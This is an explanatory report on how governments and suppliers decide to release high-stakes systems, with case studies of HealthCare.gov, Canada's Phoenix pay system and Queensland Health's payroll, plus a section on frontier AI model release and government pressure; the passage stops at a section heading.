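# Release decisions for high-stakes systems when a government is pressing

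## What is a release decision, and how can a government customer influence it?

A release decision is the decision to put a system into real use, or to give a wider group access to it. Before release, only the system's makers and testers use it, and they record any faults they find in test reports. Once the system is in use, the same faults can stop someone from receiving a benefit payment. Organisations make release decisions about payroll software, hospital record systems and aircraft, and in recent years about artificial intelligence (AI) models.

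In many of these cases the system has a government customer, meaning a public body that buys, funds or will use it, rather than one that regulates it. Any large buyer can pressure a supplier through its spending, but a government has other sources of pressure. Other parts of the same state write the laws that govern the supplier and can bar it from public contracts, and the government's leaders may have promised voters a release date.

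### From finished build to live use

A system usually goes through seven steps: internal tests, an acceptance test, a go/no-go review, a security authorisation, launch, monitoring and eventually withdrawal. The names vary, and so does the order, since security work often runs alongside the tests. US agencies publish their rules for most of these steps, so the American process is the easiest to follow.

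*Subpart 46.1* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, makes the supplier responsible for every contractual test that the government does not reserve for itself, and for offering only work that conforms to the contract. The supplier therefore tests first and decides when a build is good enough to hand over. If the government finds that the work does not conform, the FAR's *46.407 Nonconforming supplies or services* ordinarily requires the supplier to correct or replace it at no extra charge, although the government may have to pay under some contracts that reimburse the supplier's costs.

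The acceptance test comes next. It is done by or for the customer to decide whether the delivered system meets the contract, and it checks the system against acceptance criteria. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing*, from the international software testing board ISTQB, defines these as the conditions a system must satisfy before a user, customer or other authorised body accepts it. A readiness criterion is broader. It is a condition, fixed beforehand, that a system must meet before release, and it can cover things that no contract test checks, such as whether the help desk has enough staff.

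Many criteria cap the faults a system may have, which requires grading each fault by its severity, or how badly it harms the system's use. *Defect severity*, a guidance page from Aarhus University in Denmark, sets out a scale that rises from minor through normal, major and critical to blocking. A major defect disables a critical function and leaves the user no workaround, a critical defect disables the whole system, and a blocking defect stops the testing itself. The page's sample criterion is that no blocking or critical defect remains unresolved. Staff may also change a grade after the first report, which is sensible because analysis teaches them more about the fault. A system can therefore come to meet its criterion through either a repair or a regrade.

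The FAR grades nonconformances as critical, major or minor. A critical nonconformance is a departure from the contract that is likely to endanger people who use or depend on the product, or to prevent a vital agency mission. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text of the regulation, the contracting officer decides whether to accept work and ordinarily must reject it if it has a critical or major fault. But "economy or urgency" can justify an exception, so a deadline can be a reason to accept faulty work. The officer may then accept the work as it is, or on condition that the supplier finishes it by a set date. Technical staff must first advise that the product is safe to use and will do its job, and must agree to the acceptance. In urgent cases, they can give the supporting information orally and document it later. The government must receive a price cut or other compensation when it accepts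 such work, but this does nothing for members of the public whom the fault later affects.

Acceptance settles whether the supplier has done what the contract asked. The go/no-go review is a separate step in which named officials decide whether to launch the system or wait. Washington State OCIO's *GoLive Readiness* (2017), a policy of the state's chief information office, gives the decision on a major project to the project's executive sponsor, in consultation with a steering committee, and requires the agency to identify its readiness criteria. The policy covers the readiness of the people who will support and use the system as well as that of the software. California Department of Technology's *Operational Readiness Assessment (ORA)*, a template for state departments, has seven categories of readiness that cover, among other things, continuity plans and whether users are ready for the new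 functions. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency behind the health insurance site HealthCare.gov, had a comparable step in its written procedures by 2012. The Operational Readiness Review in its *XLC Reviews & Templates* was meant to ensure that a system had been implemented as planned and was ready for live use.

The General Services Administration's *4.16 Assess Readiness for Go-Live*, part of a federal playbook, schedules the assessment and a preliminary decision 30 to 60 days before launch. It also calls for a contingency plan in case the decision is no or the agency has to return to its old system. If the review happens on the eve of launch, when the old system is already gone, officials can realistically only approve. If that approval is a mistake, users lose the service and the sponsor's reputation may suffer.

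A US government information system also needs an authority to operate, which is an official's signed acceptance of the security risk of running it. The *security authorization to operate* entry in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation, so one official accepts risk on behalf of many people who never hear of it. The official mostly accepts residual risk, the risk that remains after testing and safeguards. NIST's *residual risk* entry defines the term more narrowly, as the portion of risk remaining after security measures. CMS guidance last reviewed in December 2024 gives an insider threat and a still unknown cyberattack as examples of residual risk.

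At CMS, only the chief information officer can accept this risk, and the officer cannot delegate the task. The officer receives a package that includes the security plan, an assessment of how well the safeguards work, and a list of open weaknesses with target repair dates, then grants or denies authority to operate. A grant usually lasts three years. It covers only security and privacy, so an authorized system can still pay people the wrong amount.

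The launch then carries out these officials' decision, either for everyone at once or in stages. A staged release gives access to a small group first and widens it as evidence comes in. A fault not found in testing may then affect a few hundred people before it can affect millions, though those few hundred bear the harm for the rest.

Monitoring keeps the release decision open after the system is in use. Under NIST's risk management framework, in a copy hosted by the Georgia Technology Authority, the authorising official remains answerable for the risk for as long as the system runs under a continuing authorisation. System owners track changes, assessors check the safeguards, and the official decides at set intervals whether the risk is still acceptable. If it is not, the official can require further measures or deny the authorisation in full, in which case the system is withdrawn. Withdrawing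 a system is probably a harder decision than not releasing it, because withdrawal hurts everyone who has come to rely on the system at once, while the harm from leaving a faulty system running may reach them one by one.

### The roles of government

A public body can have several roles in relation to a system at once. As customer, it has to use the finished system, so it has a reason to wait for a good one. As funder, it controls the money, sometimes for a system that another body will run. As regulator, it judges on the public's behalf whether the system is lawful and safe enough, and the launch date should not affect that judgment. The last role belongs to the minister or president who has publicly promised a launch date. A delay hurts that person politically as soon as it becomes known, whether or not the system is ready.

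One official can hold these roles at once, as in this invented case. A minister for social affairs has announced that a new system will pay housing benefit to 40,000 households from 1 July. Her department ordered the system and will pay the supplier's last instalment from her budget at launch. The office that checks benefit systems for compliance reports to her. In mid-June, testers find that the system underpays households with two part-time earners, which make up about 3 percent of the total. They grade the fault critical, and the written criterion allows no open critical faults.

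If the minister waits, she must explain a missed date within two weeks and pay to keep the old system running. If she launches, about 1,200 households will receive too little in July, and most will find out from a bank statement. She could also launch after staff agree to correct the payments by hand and someone regrades the fault as major, so that the system meets its criterion. This can happen without anyone lying, and the manual correction may even work. But the minister promised the launch date herself, and she is also the one weighing the harm to those households against missing it.

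Formal rules limit this somewhat, though the people involved all work for the agency that wants the launch. At CMS, only one named official can give the security signature, and the FAR requires the contracting officer to obtain the agreement of technical staff.

### Three kinds of pressure

The most familiar pressure is to launch by a date, as with HealthCare.gov, which had to open on 1 October 2013. Governments also press suppliers to drop their restrictions on how the customer may use a system, as the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025) has done with AI developers. They can also press suppliers to slow or limit a release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6 over security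 concerns, with access approved customer by customer.

These pressures put different people at risk. A rushed release mostly harms users. Removing limits can harm the people the customer uses the system on, who may have no vote in the customer's country. Holding back a release costs the supplier revenue and keeps a useful product from people waiting for it, even when it protects everyone else.

A developer can delay a release without a government asking. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over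 safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, chief executive Dario Amodei called that delay "substantial", since US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A government that asks a company for such a delay is asking it to lose that much time to its rivals, unless they get the same request.

The means by which a government can press are these:

- Payment: the customer can withhold money until the supplier delivers what it wants.
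- Future contracts: a supplier that disappoints one agency may lose the next order.
- Exclusion: a supply chain risk designation, a formal US finding, lets an agency bar a supplier's products from its contracts.
- Legal compulsion: a statute or an order can require a delivery or forbid a release.
- Public criticism: officials can blame a supplier by name in front of voters, investors and other customers.

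Officials seldom need to spell any of this out. When a government body with several of these means of influence makes a polite request, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the supplier agreed because the argument was good or because it feared the consequences of refusing.

### Why a frontier model differs from a one-time launch

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of data and offers it to consumers, companies and public bodies, usually as an online service. The company therefore makes the go/no-go decision, whereas an official makes it for a benefits system. The company typically works from a safety framework, its own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do before release if it finds them. An agency decides only about its own use. At CMS, for instance, the chief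 information officer signs a separate authorisation for outside services such as cloud systems. WPXI reports that Amodei has called for more government control, with mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, and a block on models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. These measures would move part of the company's decision to a regulator.

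A frontier model also has no single launch day. The developer's own staff can use it first, then a few outside testers, then selected customers, then the public, and each expansion of access is a separate release decision. Even internal use is now in dispute. In its November announcement, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI to research future models, and Amodei called for risk assessments that cover models in internal use, according to Scripps News. Staged release also gives a government more opportunities to intervene. The request about GPT-5.6 concerned which customers should get access and when, a question that hardly arises for a website that opens to everyone at once.

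Developers also update their models often. Anthropic kept releasing new models and updates in the months before its pause. A three-year authorisation suits a system that changes little. Under CMS rules, a software upgrade likely to have a substantive effect on security or privacy counts as a major change and requires a new assessment and authorisation. If a model had a new version every few months, an agency would have to reauthorise it almost continuously or apply the rule loosely and soon be running a model that its authorising official had never considered.

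For anyone writing readiness criteria, the hardest difference is that nobody has fixed the model's uses in advance. The FAR separates major from minor faults by whether they materially reduce the product's usability for its intended purpose. A benefits system has such a purpose, but a model that can draft a letter, write software or search a network for weaknesses has no particular one. A customer can therefore test the model on chosen tasks but has no complete list to work through. The purchasing rules add to the difficulty, because *FAR Overhaul* tells the government to rely on the contractor for all the inspection and testing that commercial services need before delivery. No contract may prevent an agency from doing its own inspections, but an agency that buys access to a model on these terms starts from the developer's tests.

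Developers write usage policies that set out what customers may not do with a model. Like a specification for an ordinary system, a usage policy narrows the range of uses that the developer has to vouch for. A customer that gets the limits removed may receive the same software, but the developer's tests may no longer cover the customer's uses.

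## What happened when the launch date was fixed before the system was ready?

HealthCare.gov had to enrol Americans in health insurance, and Phoenix, a Canadian government pay system, had to pay civil servants. Because neither system had the open-ended uses of a frontier model, officials could say in advance what each had to do and, in principle, test whether it worked. Both governments still launched on the planned date with important tests unfinished.

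### HealthCare.gov and its two dates

The Affordable Care Act, the health reform that became law in March 2010, required each state to have an insurance marketplace operating by 1 January 2014. The federal government had to run one for any state that did not build its own, and HealthCare.gov is its website. The fullest account of the launch is a case study by HHS OIG (2016), the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of CMS. The office's staff interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents.

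The Act set the January date but left the enrolment period to the HHS Secretary, and the first one ran from 1 October 2013 to 31 March 2014. The department had originally planned to open the site on 1 July 2013, but in mid-2012 it moved the opening to October. Yet some CMS staff and contractors believed that the law required a working site on 1 October, so they would have had little reason to ask the agency for more time.

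The schedule was tight partly because HHS spent the early period mostly on regulations. Many of its leaders also expected most states to build their own marketplaces, with as few as eight using the federal one. In the end 36 used it, and CMS did not know about 34 of them until January 2013. In 2010 a small team had taken three months to build a simpler site for browsing insurance plans, to meet a deadline that was actually in the law. Staff later said this success may have led them to underestimate the larger job.

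CMS took on the project "without effective planning or oversight practices", according to *Healthcare.gov* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. CMS ordered the core software before knowing how many states would use it, and agreed to cover the costs of the main supplier, CGI Federal, and pay it a fixed fee. Such contracts suit uncertain work, but the government pays the supplier's allowable costs even if the supplier doesn't finish. CMS later paid CGI Federal for hours spent correcting defects.

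Some readiness criteria existed on paper. GAO found that the orders for the core systems required CMS's Operational Readiness Review and a plan for checking the quality of the supplier's work. Contracting officials were not sure whether they had ever received the plan. Staff found a copy in June 2014, eight months after the launch. Program officials said they had relied on their own judgment and experience rather than the plan.

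According to Becker's Hospital Review's *What went wrong with HealthCare.gov*, GAO later examined 37 requirements for eligibility and enrolment and found that CMS had never approved 20 of them. CMS had also approved none of the 67 requirements GAO examined for the data hub, which checks applicants' details with other agencies. Without approved requirements, testers have no agreed standard for failing the software. HealthExec's *GAO report examines Healthcare.gov issues* lists a recommendation that test cases include whether each item passed or failed, which is a basic part of a test record.

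### What the reviewers and the supplier said

CMS received 18 documented warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013, by HHS OIG's count. By January 2013, the advice CMS leaders heard most often was to put one entity in charge and stop revising policy.

Two outside firms were reviewing the work that spring. TurningPoint Global Solutions, which CMS had hired, found many coding defects in February and in April listed the ten greatest risks, including inadequate planning for the number of visitors. The Secretary had hired the consulting firm McKinsey to review how CMS was managing the program. TurningPoint presented its reports only to technical staff, and McKinsey presented its recommendations only to senior officials. CMS's deputy chief information officer, the agency's chief technician on the build, said that technical staff did not know of McKinsey's findings. The officials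 who could move the launch date therefore did not get the technical reports.

CMS acted on some of the advice, though weakly. In early 2013 it put its chief operating officer in charge of the program, on top of an already large job. It did not formally announce the appointment (staff recalled that "the group sort of knew") or clearly define the officer's responsibilities.

CGI Federal had been warning CMS in weekly status reports since February 2012 that late decisions on requirements were delaying the work. The company did not ask for more time or formally request a postponement of the launch. It told the inspectors that it expected a refusal because the White House had publicly committed to 1 October. Its managers said they had followed the usual chain of command, and one official conceded, "We should have been more emphatic in warning CMS of the risks of launching."

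This account is probably sincere, but it comes from a company that had since lost the contract. The weekly reports are better evidence because CGI Federal wrote them at the time. They support its complaint about late requirements but little else. CMS staff who visited in August 2013 found developers working from outdated versions of the code and changing it without documenting the changes or checking their effect on other parts of the system. When CMS asked for a live demonstration a month before the launch, CGI Federal showed still images of the software. Two live demonstrations succeeded in the following weeks, which may have given officials too much confidence.

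The supplier also had little money at stake. GAO testified to Congress that CMS declined to pay the company about $267,000 in fees, or about 2 percent of the $12.5 million in fees that CMS did pay it for the core system.

### Cutting the system to fit the date

In May 2013, CMS asked CGI Federal for a small component that would let people create accounts before enrolment opened. It was due on 1 July. A week after that date, CMS technicians found 105 defects in it. One official told HHS OIG that this was the first inkling of how bad things were. In August, CMS moved 60 people from other work to join the 51 already on the project.

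CMS also began to remove functions. By mid-August it was drawing up a list of "minimum essential capabilities" with CGI Federal. The site had to take in an applicant's information, determine eligibility and let the person select a plan. The list was a kind of readiness criterion, but officials wrote it about six weeks before the launch, based on what they could deliver by 1 October, so it could not show that the date was wrong. Officials at Queensland Health, an Australian state health department, had done something similar when they rewrote the acceptance criteria for a payroll system.

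The Spanish-language site, which mattered to White House staff, was delayed until early December. CMS delayed the small-business marketplace by a month, then by another year. It also removed a tool that let people see plans and estimated premiums without completing a full application, because tests had shown that the tool gave inaccurate information.

That last cut seemed harmless because CMS did not consider the tool critical. But QSSI, the contractor for the account system, had expected many visitors to browse without an account. It did not know that everyone would have to pass through its system, so it planned for too little traffic. CMS officials later said that the tool would have required an account anyway, so the cut may not have caused the bottleneck. Still, it revealed a misunderstanding that a test of the complete site would probably have exposed earlier.

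CMS never completed an end-to-end test, which follows a simulated user through every connected part of a system, because the parts arrived too late. By August, both CMS's technical staff and its contractors knew they could not fully test the site's functions before October. The technical team said it had prioritized launching on time over testing and fixing performance problems. One official described the launch itself as a test, with repairs to follow, as had happened with Medicare Part D, the drug benefit CMS had introduced some years earlier.

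Load testing came even later, on 26 September, when CMS technicians ran limited performance tests and found that the site could support far fewer simultaneous users than planned. They drove straight to Terremark, which supplied the computing capacity, and asked it to double that capacity within 72 hours. Terremark rented planes to fly in equipment meant for other clients. By 29 September testers reported that the site could support many more users, and a technical official told the CMS Administrator and the government's chief technology officer that capacity was no longer a critical problem.

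More hardware could not fix the software, though. CMS discovered after the launch that some operations queried the database more than 100 times when one or two queries should have been enough. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2015) lists coding errors and inadequate capacity planning among the causes of the failure. According to a passage of GAO's report quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *GAO rips for continued flaws*, missing functions and incomplete tests meant that CMS "did not have reasonable assurance" that the systems would work.

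### The security signature and the first day

Each main part of the site needed an authority to operate. CMS's chief information officer signed full three-year authorisations for the account system in March 2013 and for the data hub in early September. The core marketplace software still had none on 24 September, when the agency's chief information security officer objected that it did not reasonably meet CMS's security requirements, citing the lack of security testing.

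The launch went ahead despite the objection. According to HHS OIG, the Administrator, the chief information officer and the chief operating officer agreed that someone more senior than the chief information officer should sign. On 27 September the Administrator signed a six-month interim authorisation, on condition that staff monitored the system continuously and completed the security tests within that time. CMS ran more tests in December, and the chief information officer signed a full one-year authorisation in March 2014.

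The authorisation had some merit. A named official accepted the risk openly, for a limited period, and on conditions that CMS then met. But it was also the one formal step at which somebody could have stopped the launch simply by not signing, and the decision passed from the official who normally judged security to the head of the agency that had to open the site. Two days later the Administrator wrote to the government's chief technology officer that the site would be ready. The Secretary, who set the enrolment period, was the other official who could have postponed the opening. CMS's top security official later testified to Congress that the agency's leaders had not been properly briefed on the problems found in that week's security testing.

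The site opened on 1 October 2013, the morning the federal government shut down for lack of funding. The shutdown cut staff in the key CMS offices to about a third of normal. About 250,000 people were on the site at once, five times as many as CMS had anticipated, and outages began within two hours. Six people submitted an application and selected a plan that day.

Heavy traffic, which officials blamed at first, was only part of the problem. CMS and its contractors soon found software faults unrelated to the number of visitors. They had trouble seeing these faults because the programmers had to log in through the same overloaded account system as the public.

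### The repair and its measures

On 22 October HHS announced new leadership for the repair. The government's chief technology officer had meanwhile recruited engineers from technology companies. They decided with CMS and its contractors to fix the existing code rather than start again. By late October the work was moving to a single command centre, and CMS put QSSI in charge of coordinating all the technical work, a role that advisers had suggested before the launch. The board that approved software changes had often cancelled its meetings during development, but it now began to meet daily.

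At first the team had no tool to show whether the site was up, and often found out from CNN. After CMS bought monitoring tools, it could report its progress in numbers.

HHS had meanwhile set another fixed date, promising that the site would work smoothly for the "vast majority" of users by the end of November. It apparently relied on assurances the outside engineers had given the White House. The CMS leaders at the command centre learned of the target only after HHS had chosen it. This time the team met the date, at least by the measures CMS published. The site worked 42 percent of the time in early November and more than 90 percent by the end of the month, when it could handle over 35,000 simultaneous users without crashing.

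These were improvements, though the standard was modest. A site that works 90 percent of the time can be down for more than two hours a day. The 35,000 users were also fewer than the roughly 50,000 that CMS's forecast implied for the first day. When demand exceeded capacity, CMS now held visitors in an online waiting room, which kept the site running but did not enrol them faster.

Neither measure covered whether the site made correct decisions about applicants. By February 2014, the marketplace had about 2.9 million cases in which an applicant's details did not match official data or could not be checked. Some 2.6 million of them were unresolved because the marketplace's computers could not resolve them. CMS could not be sure that these applicants qualified until staff resolved their cases, although a mismatch did not mean that an applicant was wrong or ineligible. Contractors did not start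 working through the cases until May.

The repair worked on the measure that mattered most to the public, which was enrolment. About 1.2 million people had selected a plan through the site by 28 December, and 5.4 million had by the end of the first enrolment period. The repair also helped raise CMS's estimate for six main contracts from $464 million to $824 million, although part of the increase paid for added work.

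### Phoenix: a smaller budget and a smaller system

In 2009, Canada's government began replacing the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. One project moved the pay work of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and another gave all 101 departments and agencies new pay software called Phoenix. The government expected the two projects to save about $70 million a year starting in 2016–17, mainly by employing fewer pay advisors, the specialists who process pay and correct errors.

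Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, hired IBM in June 2011 to help design and install the software. In spring 2012 IBM told the department that building and launching Phoenix would cost $274 million. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls federal spending, had approved $155 million three years earlier. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) found that the department did not consider asking for the additional $119 million. Instead, the three executives responsible for the project worked with IBM to make the system fit the budget.

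The executives removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, which employees receive, for example, after temporarily filling a superior's post. They planned to add these functions only after every department had moved to Phoenix. They also decided not to test some functions, assigned fewer people to the work, and shortened the gap between the two planned waves of departments from seven months to two. Nobody recalculated the expected savings, which depended on the automation that the executives were cutting.

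IBM had warned its customer clearly and early about money, and then helped carry out the customer's response. The Auditor General examined the department's conduct, not IBM's, so the audit contains little about what IBM advised on the launch itself.

The department could have used as its criterion the 984 functions it had identified that pay advisors would need from the start. The auditors reviewed 111 of them and found 30 missing at launch. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed the department's tests, and the department had not retested them. It never tested Phoenix as a whole. It also did not complete the final user tests, and four of the six departments whose pay advisors took part said the criteria for passing or failing were unclear.

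A pilot in one department would have shown how Phoenix worked with real staff while the old system still issued the pay. The executives cancelled it in June 2015 because critical functions had major defects and the system was unstable. Rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch, so they went ahead without it. The defects were strong evidence that the system was not ready, but the executives treated them as a scheduling problem.

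The pay advisors who would use Phoenix were not ready either. Before the move to Miramichi, an advisor handled 184 employees' files on average. The department expected 200 after the move and 400 with Phoenix. In July 2015 it knew that the advisors in Miramichi, many of them new to the job, could manage only about 150. It kept the target and later sent the centre another 92,000 files.

### What the deciding officials heard

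Government guidance called for an independent review before a launch of this kind. The department hired S.i. Systems, which concluded in January 2016 that Phoenix was ready. The Auditor General of Canada did not accept that this review was independent. The Phoenix executives had authority over the reviewers, helped write the interview questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The firm's positive conclusion also contradicted its own findings, which included security risks and untested contingency plans. The department's internal auditors planned four audits of Phoenix but did none.

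A better review came from outside the department. The Treasury Board's secretariat hired Gartner, an information technology consultancy, after other departments voiced concerns. Gartner reported on 11 February 2016, thirteen days before the launch, that Phoenix might not pay people accurately and on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system alongside Phoenix. The secretariat passed the report on, but the Phoenix executives did not consider its findings before they launched.

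Fourteen departments and agencies, including some of the largest in the government, had also told the department in January that they had significant concerns. It still rated departments as ready in its reports. It could not later explain how it had calculated some of the ratings, and the checklists behind them included warnings that hundreds of employees might receive the wrong pay or none.

On 29 January the department briefed more than 30 deputy ministers and associate deputy ministers, the senior civil servants who run departments. Its representatives said Phoenix had over 100 outstanding defects but that staff had manual solutions for them. The meeting was advisory, and those attending could not formally challenge the plan there. On 18 February the executives told their own Deputy Minister that everything was ready, without mentioning the significant problems they knew of or the risks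 Gartner had identified.

The Deputy Minister was responsible for oversight and could presumably have stopped the launch, but everything he was told about the project came from the three executives. Research on distorted status reports gives good reason to distrust that arrangement. The project's formal documents gave the launch decision to those same executives, and nobody recorded that they had made it. The Auditor General doubted that they fully understood how serious the problems were, so the briefing may have reflected their own misjudgment as much as any wish to conceal.

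Phoenix went live in 34 departments on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. About 30 percent of employees had errors in the pay issued on 6 April 2016, and a year later the share was about 51 percent. If the payroll was still near 290,000 people, that is almost 150,000 wrong paycheques in one pay run. By the end of June 2017, the government had over $520 million in overpayments and underpayments outstanding and more than 494,500 pay requests waiting. The department's contingency plan, finished less than two weeks before the launch, was of little help because it dealt mostly with a complete system failure, while Phoenix kept running but paid people incorrectly.

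### Was a delay politically impossible?

The argument that HealthCare.gov's launch could not be delayed had a real basis. The House of Representatives voted more than 60 times in six years to change or repeal the Affordable Care Act, and some HHS and CMS staff feared that missing the date would encourage those efforts. The White House had publicly promised a 1 October launch, and people without insurance were waiting for it.

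But nobody tested the claim by asking for a delay, and HHS OIG found no formal discussion of one between January and October 2013. CMS had also recently launched another website late. The Medicare Part D site missed its planned date and two later ones, opened three weeks late and went on to operate. HHS moved other dates in the same program without much trouble, such as in December 2013, when it gave people nine more days to sign up for coverage from 1 January. Keeping the launch date did not prevent political damage either, since Congress held ten hearings on the program before the end of November.

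The January date limited how long CMS could wait, because people needed time to choose a plan before coverage began. But the repaired site enrolled most of its first 1.2 million people in the last weeks of the year, so a delay of a month or more would not necessarily have broken the law. It is less certain that a delay would have produced a better site. The outside engineers came because the failure was public, and without them the same managers might have run the project in October much as they had in September. A delay would have helped only if CMS had used it for the end-to-end and load tests it had skipped.

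CMS could also have opened the site to a few states or a limited number of users first. An HHS official said afterwards that "launching to 300 million Americans on day one was a crazy idea". A limited launch would have broken the promise to some people, but to fewer than the actual launch did.

In Canada, the obstacles to delaying the launch were largely administrative. The Auditor General of Canada reports that the department gave the deputy ministers three reasons for not waiting: it lacked the money and pay advisors to keep the old system going, it would have to ask the Treasury Board for more funds, and the next chance to launch might be a long way off. None was a legal deadline. The first was a serious problem, but the government had created it by cutting pay advisors before it knew that the replacement worked. The department had already avoided asking the Treasury Board for more funds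 in 2012, and the system's failure later cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars.

The old system was still paying most departments when the first 34 moved to Phoenix, so the department could at least have held back the second wave. Keeping the original seven-month gap would have given it until about September to watch the first wave before deciding whether to move the rest. The auditors worked out the 30 percent error rate for the 6 April pay run only later, and officials may not have known it at the time. But they had complaints and a growing backlog of pay requests when they moved the remaining 67 departments to Phoenix, fifteen days after that pay run.

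## What happened to written acceptance criteria when the deadline came?

Several departments that tested Phoenix complained that the criteria for passing were unclear. Queensland Health, in Australia, had clear criteria for its new payroll system. The test plan allowed no open faults in the two worst grades, yet officials launched the system in March 2010 with such faults still open. The British Post Office also graded faults before it accepted Horizon, its branch accounting system, in 1999.

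### A payroll in need of replacement

Queensland Health's old payroll system, LATTICE, paid about 78,000 people, and its vendor had stopped supporting it. IBM became the main contractor for a replacement in 2007, and the state expected the new system to be live by mid-2008, according to Information Age's *Qld's $183m child safety IT redevelopment slammed*. CorpTech, the state's technology agency, managed the contract. Queensland Health, CorpTech and IBM all had members on the project's board, so IBM helped to decide when its own work was good enough.

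The most thorough account is Chesterman's *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (2013), for which Chesterman, a retired judge, took evidence from the officials and IBM. He found that the parties had allowed only about a month to define what the system had to do. A hospital group's chief information officer told him that this step had taken three years in the group's own successful project. IBM thought its job was to build what the resulting documents described, while state officials believed they had bought a system that paid people correctly, even if the documents were incomplete. The two sides therefore disagreed about what a defect was, which became important once testers began to count defects.

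### A speed test with a penalty

In November 2008 the state had a good chance to hold IBM to a measurable standard. Queensland Health doubted that the new system could calculate pay quickly enough, so CorpTech's contract manager and a lawyer wrote a test into a contract amendment. If IBM failed the test, the amendment would have no effect and IBM would be in default.

The test limits were 8 hours for the Sunday part of the pay run and 6 hours for the Monday part. These were shorter than the 12 and 8 hours planned for real use because the test left out corrections to earlier pay. A test run on 2 November took almost 12 hours. By 10 December the Sunday part took 8 hours and 34 minutes and the Monday part more than 10 hours. A Queensland Health committee recorded that IBM had passed "half" of the gate, although both times were over the limit. The parties moved the deadline three times, from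 30 November to 23 December, and on that final day the committee recommended letting IBM through the gate.

The wording of the amendment had made this easier. It allowed the state to accept an improvement plan instead of the required times if IBM carried out the plan and proved the results by the end of November. In December, CorpTech took the view that IBM had missed the gate but had an action plan. IBM later argued that some state officials had not thought the failure significant, and the committee's minutes support that. Chesterman still called it "a grave error" not to use the penalty, because the state could have used IBM's default to renegotiate the whole project.

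CorpTech's contract managers had a lawyer draft a notice of breach in 2008 and again in March 2009, but each time their superiors chose to negotiate. Malcolm Grierson, the most senior official responsible for the project, wanted to settle what the system had to do and then see how IBM performed. In June 2009 the state agreed to another contract change, paid IBM A$9 million in connection with it, and moved the launch to November. Natalie MacDonald, the official who authorised the change, told the inquiry that the state had little capacity to resist IBM's requests. Officials wanted to finish the project and avoid public criticism of how CorpTech had managed it.

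### The rule against severe defects

The project's acceptance test, which it called user acceptance testing, had separate criteria. The test plan set out four grades of defect:

- Severity 1, "showstopper": a component does not work at all and there is no way round the fault.
- Severity 2, "major": a major component does not work, or the system calculates pay incorrectly.
- Severity 3, "minor": a small part does not work, but staff have a workaround.
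- Severity 4, "cosmetic": the fault is a matter of spelling, alignment or format.

The system could enter user acceptance testing only when no Severity 1 or 2 defects remained from earlier tests, and could leave only when none remained from user acceptance testing either. This was a sensible rule for a payroll, since it made a wrong payment a Severity 2 defect. But under the definition of Severity 3, officials who found a manual way to correct a wrong payment could argue for downgrading the defect to Severity 3 without changing the software.

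The state had already been lenient about earlier tests. KJ Ross and Associates, a testing firm working for Queensland Health, audited IBM's own system tests. In December 2008 it reported that IBM had not met the exit criteria. In April 2009 it warned that some requirements might have gone untested. About a week later the state accepted IBM's report that the system tests were complete.

The third phase of user acceptance testing began on 6 May 2009 with many Severity 2 defects open. Six days later the board agreed to "disregard all current language" about severities and defects. From then on, issues would be classed either as problems for the launch or as things that could wait. An IBM manager told the inquiry that this let the parties get past arguments they had failed to settle. It was reasonable to ask whether a fault had to delay the launch, but the written definitions already covered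 that question and had been drawn up before anyone was in a hurry.

A further milestone, due on 31 July, required that there be no Severity 1 or 2 errors, "or as determined by the Project Board". Four days before, two officials reported that Queensland Health, IBM and CorpTech had agreed to reclassify a number of Severity 2 defects as "Severity 3, Priority 0", so that IBM could fix them by the end of testing instead of by the milestone. In their briefing, the officials gave no reason why the defects deserved a lower grade. One of them, James Brown, said he had relied on the working group that had assessed how the errors would affect the business.

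The third phase stopped on 17 August, after testers had recorded 1,003 defects, 691 of them major. The fourth began on 3 September with 11 Severity 2 defects outstanding. The project's directorate, which advised the board, had agreed to permit them. Testers found another 1,007 defects in the fourth phase, including 14 showstoppers and 805 major ones, which brought the total for all four phases to 2,422.

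On 24 December 2009 a contract change replaced the exit rule. The new rule allowed no Severity 1 defects and required the parties to have "a comprehensive management plan" for the remaining defects. The same change deemed the system to have passed. In January the test manager still listed 26 defects in the two worst grades.

IBM no longer had to repair the software under the new rule, but somebody had to write a plan, which is possible for software in almost any condition. The changes had "a significant effect" on letting the project pass, according to a report by the state's Auditor-General quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Outstanding Success or Nightmare*. The board reasoned that a number of the Severity 2 defects had acceptable workarounds and would not lead to incorrect pay. It expected IBM to make the first repairs before the first pay run.

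David Manfield, an independent expert who advised the inquiry, said that changing a defect's grade is generally acceptable if the board considers it and someone documents it well. A workaround can also justify a lower grade, though the defect still needs fixing. But the scale of the changes in Queensland worried him. In a report quoted in iTnews' *QLD Govt contributed to payroll project 'death spiral'*, he wrote that the state had taken an immature system through overlapping test cycles to meet "a time imperative".

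Janette Jones, a Queensland Health official who knew the payroll well, complained in January 2010 that the management plan had too many items. She later explained that nobody had analysed some of them and that two versions of the plan were in circulation. On 1 February the directorate rated the handling of defects green in its status report, but noted that staff might not manage the necessary work in the time available. Each workaround may have been acceptable on its own, but payroll staff would have to carry out all of them every fortnight. Manfield found that nobody had assessed the risk of having so many workarounds.

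### The tester's report and IBM's answer

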